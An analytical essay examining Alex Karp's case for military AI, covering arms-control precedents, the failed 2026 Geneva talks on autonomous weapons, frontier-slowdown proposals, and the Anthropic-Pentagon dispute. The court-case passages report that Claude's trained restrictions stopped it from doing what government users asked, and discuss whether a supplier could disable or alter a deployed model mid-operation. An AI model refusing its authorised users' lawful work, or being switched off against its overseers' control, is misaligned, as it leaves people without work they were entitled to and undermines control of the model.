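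His recent remarks put more weight on the harm from regulation. In July 2026 he said that Europe had "regulated itself out of business" and urged the Trump administration not to follow its example and not to ban open models, whose files anyone can download (Moriarty, 2026, *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*). This is consistent with his 2023 call for guardrails, since he could favour strict rules for power grids and few for everything else. But a developer cannot enforce limits on a model that others run on their own computers, and adversaries can download it too.

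### Agreements between rivals

Supporters of arms control reply that bitter rivals have agreed to limits before. Even Ferguson, who thinks AI arms control is hopeless, calls the Cold War system of nuclear treaties and inspections "remarkably successful". Biological weapons are a harder case for this argument, because one side cheated on the agreement.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said their consequences were "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable", almost the words the Future of Life Institute later used about AI. In 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities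 blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Karp is right about the adversary in this case, since the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program despite signing a treaty that banned it. But the United States does not seem to have been harmed by its restraint, because it gave up a weapon it did not much need. It could still threaten nuclear retaliation, and germs were of doubtful use in battle, since they act slowly and may infect the side that releases them.

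Governments would find it harder to give up drones that find targets, which armies use every day, than biological weapons. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a better precedent for frontier models, if their makers really cannot control them. In either case, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which continued after it signed the ban, is a warning against relying on signatures alone.

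Ferguson thinks that inspection would not solve the problem. Software and training data are easy to hide or falsify, so he calls reliable verification "nearly impossible". He adds that no great power would let a rival's inspectors near its most advanced systems, because the visit would be an opportunity for spying. (Ferguson invests in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, so he has money at stake in continued development.)

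Karp's argument is strong for weapons, because an inspector can count drones on an airfield but cannot tell whether tomorrow's software update will let them fire without permission. Training a frontier model is harder to hide. Scharre pointed out that it takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which a single company in Taiwan was making with technology from only three countries: Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Governments that controlled those chips could restrict the largest training runs and leave about 99 per cent of AI applications alone. Efficient training methods and smuggled chips would weaken such controls, but chips are at least physical objects that inspectors can count. A pause on frontier training, which Karp attacks, would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on the weapons he wants to build.

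Rivals can also cooperate without limiting any weapon. Scharre said the United States shared the technology behind permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with its competitors. A Soviet bomb in the hands of a rogue commander would have been dangerous to Americans too. Karp's guardrails for power grids and defence networks might be worth sharing for the same reason.

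### Whether there is an arms race

Karp wrote that an arms race "has begun". Scharre disagreed in the 2024 interview, saying "we are not in an arms race." He saw intense competition between companies and countries over the technology, but he cited independent estimates that the American military was spending about 1 per cent of its budget on AI, which he said was "not even a priority". Karp and Zamiska use a similar figure to argue that the United States is neglecting its defence. Low spending is compatible with both views, since a country could be falling behind in an arms race without recognising it.

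The Carnegie Council's introduction to the interview also applies the caution to the word "deterrence". Scharre did not develop the point in the interview, though his interviewer, Anja Kaspersen, credited *Army of None* with exploring the limits of classical ideas of deterrence.

His budget estimate covered only the United States and is now two years old. According to Ferguson, the Pentagon published a plan in December 2025 to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, and says China leads the world in software for controlling swarms. Chinese firms have flown displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones.

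This is good evidence of industrial capacity but weaker evidence of military AI. Ferguson does not separate civilian drones from military ones, and a rehearsed display is far easier than a battle in which the enemy jams signals and shoots down aircraft. He also writes that China is "severely deficient" in the data needed to train military AI, largely because it has not fought a war since 1979. Still, he reports that China is developing military swarms, which supports the modest form of premise 3, that a major rival is proceeding now. It does not show that China would proceed regardless of what agreement was in place.

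Karp added another argument in the August 2024 interview, where he named China, Russia and Iran as likely enemies. He said that when two sides have equal technology, the one with fewer scruples has "a huge advantage". He meant this as a reason to build faster, but it is also a reason to want a verified ban on autonomous weapons, which would take these weapons away from the side more willing to misuse them. However, an unscrupulous government is also more likely to cheat on a ban.

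In his newsletter, Ashkenas rejected Karp's aim outright. His answer to whether to build intelligent killing machines was "You don't", and he wanted to reach agreement with adversaries on the point. But he expected Karp's argument to prevail in the military unless there was a strong and immediate global effort against it. He found any other outcome hard to imagine without credible evidence that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would stay out of the race.

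### The Geneva talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for thirteen years. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

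The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to settle whether negotiations would begin. The Future of Life Institute had co-sponsored a forum in New York that September where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate one within a year.

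The attempt failed just before five in the morning on 21 November, after delegates could not overcome Russian objections in an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's report, says that they settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

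Russia opposed a binding treaty, as Karp would have predicted. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel opposed it too. If this is correct, the outcome does not show that adversaries would have refused an American offer of restraint, because the United States made none. A treaty also would not have stopped most of the work Karp defends, because software that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon.

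### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Support for slowing frontier AI has spread to the companies that build it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump dismissed fears of rogue AI as a "hoax" two days after Amodei's call.

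In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he does not want a general pause. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. American legislation would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so Karp's objection applies here too. The strength of that objection depends on the size of the American lead. A three-month wait would do little harm if rivals are a year behind, but could lose the lead if they are two months behind. Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity.

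Karp does not seem to have answered Amodei's proposals directly, but he has said a good deal about pauses and risk. In November 2025, he told Axios that the United States must "absorb a lot of risk" (*U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race*, 2025). In early September 2026, before Amodei's call, he said that being left behind might be more dangerous for countries than AI's harmful effects (IANS, *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries*, 2026).

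In March 2026, Karp reportedly said that he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely" if the United States had no adversaries. Gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), which carries the quotation, is a machine-written article that relies on a social media post, so the wording may be inexact. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) carried the same words on 13 September, the day after Amodei's call, but this appears to be the old remark recirculating.

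If Karp said it, he accepts that the technology is dangerous enough to stop and objects only that rivals would not stop too. Evidence that they would stop should then change his mind. That fits badly with his statement to a Senate meeting on AI and national security, which urged the country to seize its "first-mover advantage" in military AI "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries". He could reconcile the two by favouring a pause on frontier models but not on military software, though he would then have to draw the distinction his 2023 essay blurs.

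On 17 September a CNBC presenter asked Karp for his view on that week's safety warnings. He replied that there were different kinds of safety issues, and that his customers were "livid" that AI companies were absorbing their data and business methods into models that competitors could use. In the exchange that Tech Times UK reports, he did not say whether frontier development should slow down.

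## What engineers owe the state, and what Palantir gains

Karp's fifth premise is that Silicon Valley's engineers owe the United States help writing the software for AI weapons, because the country made their success possible. In the 2023 essay, he asked only that they understand the debt, "even if it remains unpaid", but in his later book he made repaying it an obligation.

### The argument from debt

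Technology companies rely on American courts, patents and security, and the state paid for some of the technology they build on. In *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, a critical article published in Fortune the day after the essay appeared, Meyer (2023) acknowledged that the internet began as a project of the Defense Department's research agency. People who have gained so much from a common effort plausibly owe something back.

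It is less clear why engineers should repay the state with software. People normally repay it through tax, which pays for the Marines whatever the taxpayer's job. Karp's essay does not mention tax. If the debt grows with a person's fortune, founders and large shareholders owe the most, and a salaried engineer who moved to California last year owes very little. Selling software to the army at a profit is also an odd way to repay the state, since the state is paying for the software.

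Karp could make a better case by appealing to engineers' skill. A doctor who comes across a road accident has a duty that the other passers-by don't, because only she can help. It doesn't matter who paid for her training. Similarly, engineers might have a duty to help if the country badly needs software that few other people can write. But this duty depends on the need, and therefore on Karp's first four premises. It also weakens when others are able and willing to do the work, as Palantir was when Google gave up Project Maven.

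A duty to help has limits too. A doctor who owes the army two years of service must treat its soldiers, but she does not have to assist at an abusive interrogation. Karp's argument easily supports paying tax and gives some support to accepting defence work, but it does not show that an engineer must build whatever the government orders. When a democracy wants to compel service, it can pass a law that applies to everyone. Palantir moved in that direction in its April 2026 post, which called for national service to be "a universal duty", Common Dreams reports. Such a duty does not single out engineers, so it no longer concerns what Silicon Valley in particular owes.

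### The Google and Microsoft letters

Karp cites two employee protests as evidence that engineers are failing in this duty. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven. They wrote that helping the government with "military surveillance — and potentially lethal outcomes" was not acceptable, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply the US Army with headsets. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote, but the company went ahead.

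The Google employees objected to what their company was helping the military do, whereas the sentence Karp quotes from the Microsoft letter is about consent. Someone could write that sentence and still believe the army should have the headsets, as long as the people building them had agreed to weapons work.

Karp does not name Project Maven, and he describes the Google contract as work on a system for planning and carrying out special forces operations. He leaves out that Palantir took over the work, a fact Meyer mentioned the next day. The omission matters because this is the essay's main example of a technology company letting the country down, and Palantir gained from it.

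Employees protested in both cases, but only Google withdrew. A company can usually replace an employee who refuses a project, and Karp does not object to individuals leaving. Meyer reports that Karp said earlier in 2023 that staff unhappy with Palantir's military contracts should go. When a company refuses, the government loses the whole product and has to find another supplier. A company can also sell to the military under a contract that rules out certain uses. Karp did not discuss such contracts in 2023, although they became the main point of conflict three years later.

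He also wrote that he feared the views of a generation of engineers had "meaningfully drifted" from the centre of American public opinion. He cites no poll of engineers or the public, and two letters cannot show what either group thinks. Even a large gap would not show who was right, since a majority can be wrong about a war or a weapon.

### From refusing the work to setting conditions

Karp's complaint that Silicon Valley will not work for the military no longer describes its leading AI companies. OpenAI loosened its rule on military use in 2024, and Google did the same with its AI principles in 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all signed contracts with the Pentagon by March 2026. But each contract restricted how the military could use the technology, and the Pentagon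 wanted the restrictions removed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resisted, though it had been a willing supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

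In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

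Amodei refused on Anthropic's behalf on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

### Both sides' reasons

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. That is a judgement about a product, and a better model could change it. An engineer who warns the army that a product is not reliable enough is not shirking a duty to it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough.

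The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who decides how Claude is used. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, feared that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. If that is true, his worry is reasonable, because an officer cannot call a supplier during a raid.

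Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised the matter with Palantir, and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

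Two courts have reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, so it had no technical means of enforcing its two limits.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a broader 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered the point about access by saying that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one. The judges can both be right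 about the technology, since a company with no control over the current model can still change later versions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, and an openly stated contract term is neither. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. If the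 military can replace a leading supplier in about seven months, the argument from scarce skill supports only a weak duty for that supplier to accept every term.

Few people in the dispute defend a duty to supply the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that operations depend on. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but it does not by itself justify cutting the company off from every other military contractor.

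The case also bears on Karp's claim about public opinion. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as Karp might have expected. But so did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, a group of Catholic theologians, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta. Although the briefs address points of law and don't measure public opinion, they make it harder to attribute the misgivings to the politics of coastal engineers.

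### Who should control the weapon

Karp commented on the dispute in early March 2026 at a conference held by the venture capital firm a16z. He warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also "screw[ed] the military", the government would nationalise its technology. (Gioino gives the verb as "screw" in one place and "sue" in another. "Screw" seems likelier, because Anthropic did not sue until 9 March.) Unlike the argument about debt, this one gives companies a selfish reason to cooperate, and a person could believe it without thinking that engineers owe the state anything.

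Two weeks later a16z published *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), which makes the same comparison as Karp but does not mention him. Torenberg imagines President Truman learning in 1945 that a private company, McBombalds, has built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, will supply bombs only with a switch that disarms them over populated areas. The company keeps its own bombs and can disable the switch. Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious. But he argues that the only choice now is "whom to entrust" with such weapons, and that critics of the government have to explain why somebody else deserves the power.

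This is a fair demand, since nobody elected Amodei, but the story is less fair to Anthropic. Judge Lin found no switch in the models the Pentagon uses. Truman has only one seller, while Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many. McBombalds also doubts the customer's judgement, whereas Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because its own product might fail.

Torenberg's argument also supports a stronger conclusion than he needs. If the danger is that a private company owns a weapon this powerful, a contract for "all lawful uses" does not remove the danger, because McBombalds would still own its bombs. Public ownership would remove it, and Karp presents that outcome as a threat.

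### Palantir's interest

The stake Karp discloses does not refute his argument, just as suspect motives would not refute the case for a pause. His motive matters where readers have to take his word, as when he writes that adversaries "will proceed". Meyer, who warns readers about self-interest, notes that China's progress in military AI may be great enough to justify Karp's policy, but that the "knockout evidence isn't public".

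Agreement from other well-informed people adds little support to Karp's argument when they share his financial interest. Meyer points out that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also said that a pause would only benefit China, and that Schmidt's firm had invested in a military AI company.

Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny, because a reputation for safety is valuable to a company preparing to go public. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had made the threat explicit before Amodei refused, so the refusal was at least not an easy way to make money.

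Karp's claim that Palantir's interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned" is harder to accept than his disclosure. Those interests overlap when the country needs good military software and Palantir supplies it, but they diverge if a rival sells something cheaper that works as well, or if an agreement with an adversary would make Americans safer with fewer weapons. Palantir also earns money from government work that has little to do with deterring foreign armies. The Nation (2026) reports an open-ended contract worth $1 billion with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

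The Anthropic dispute complicated these interests. Palantir's AI platform ran partly on Claude, and Gioino writes that the threatened ban directly endangered Palantir's business because the company would have to rebuild its systems around other models mid-contract. Karp still aimed his public criticism at the AI companies. That may show that he puts conviction above short-term profit, or only that Palantir cannot risk a quarrel with its most important customer.

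The war with Iran gave Karp better evidence than he had in 2023 that general-purpose models matter to armed forces. American forces used Palantir's Maven system on the first day, and Gioino reports that the Pentagon confirmed Claude had been key to its preparations for the strike, which came the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. The military's use of Maven and Claude counts as use of AI weapons in the wide sense, and it supports Karp's view that software has become part of hard power. It does not show whether the software made the strikes more accurate.

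### Allies and accountability

Meyer also warned that technology companies that tied themselves to the American military could lose trust abroad. He recalled that Edward Snowden's revelations of American spying had outraged allies, and that Trump's first presidency had made the United States look unreliable. Events in June 2026 support his warning. The American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and Indian developers lost access to them overnight, Constantin reports. A foreign ministry choosing an American supplier now has to consider that Washington may cut off its access. Karp wants the United States and its allies to keep a common advantage, which will be harder if the allies build their own systems to avoid that risk.

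Afina asks who holds the suppliers to account. She accepts that defence companies need some secrecy and can act faster than governments. But a democracy also keeps control of weapons through its slow public procedures for buying them. She thinks a few companies hold data that practically puts them "on par with states". She writes that companies lose the right to say "Oops" where a mistake can kill civilians. She wants stronger oversight of defence spending, reform of the way governments buy military technology, and binding rules for the companies.

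A presidential memo of June 2026 has since tightened Washington's control over suppliers by requiring them to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. The memo limits what a company can do to its military customers, but Afina is also concerned about what companies and governments might do together, and whom else the companies might supply. Palantir may never have done business in Russia, but Afina points out that it could in future unless its contracts forbid it.
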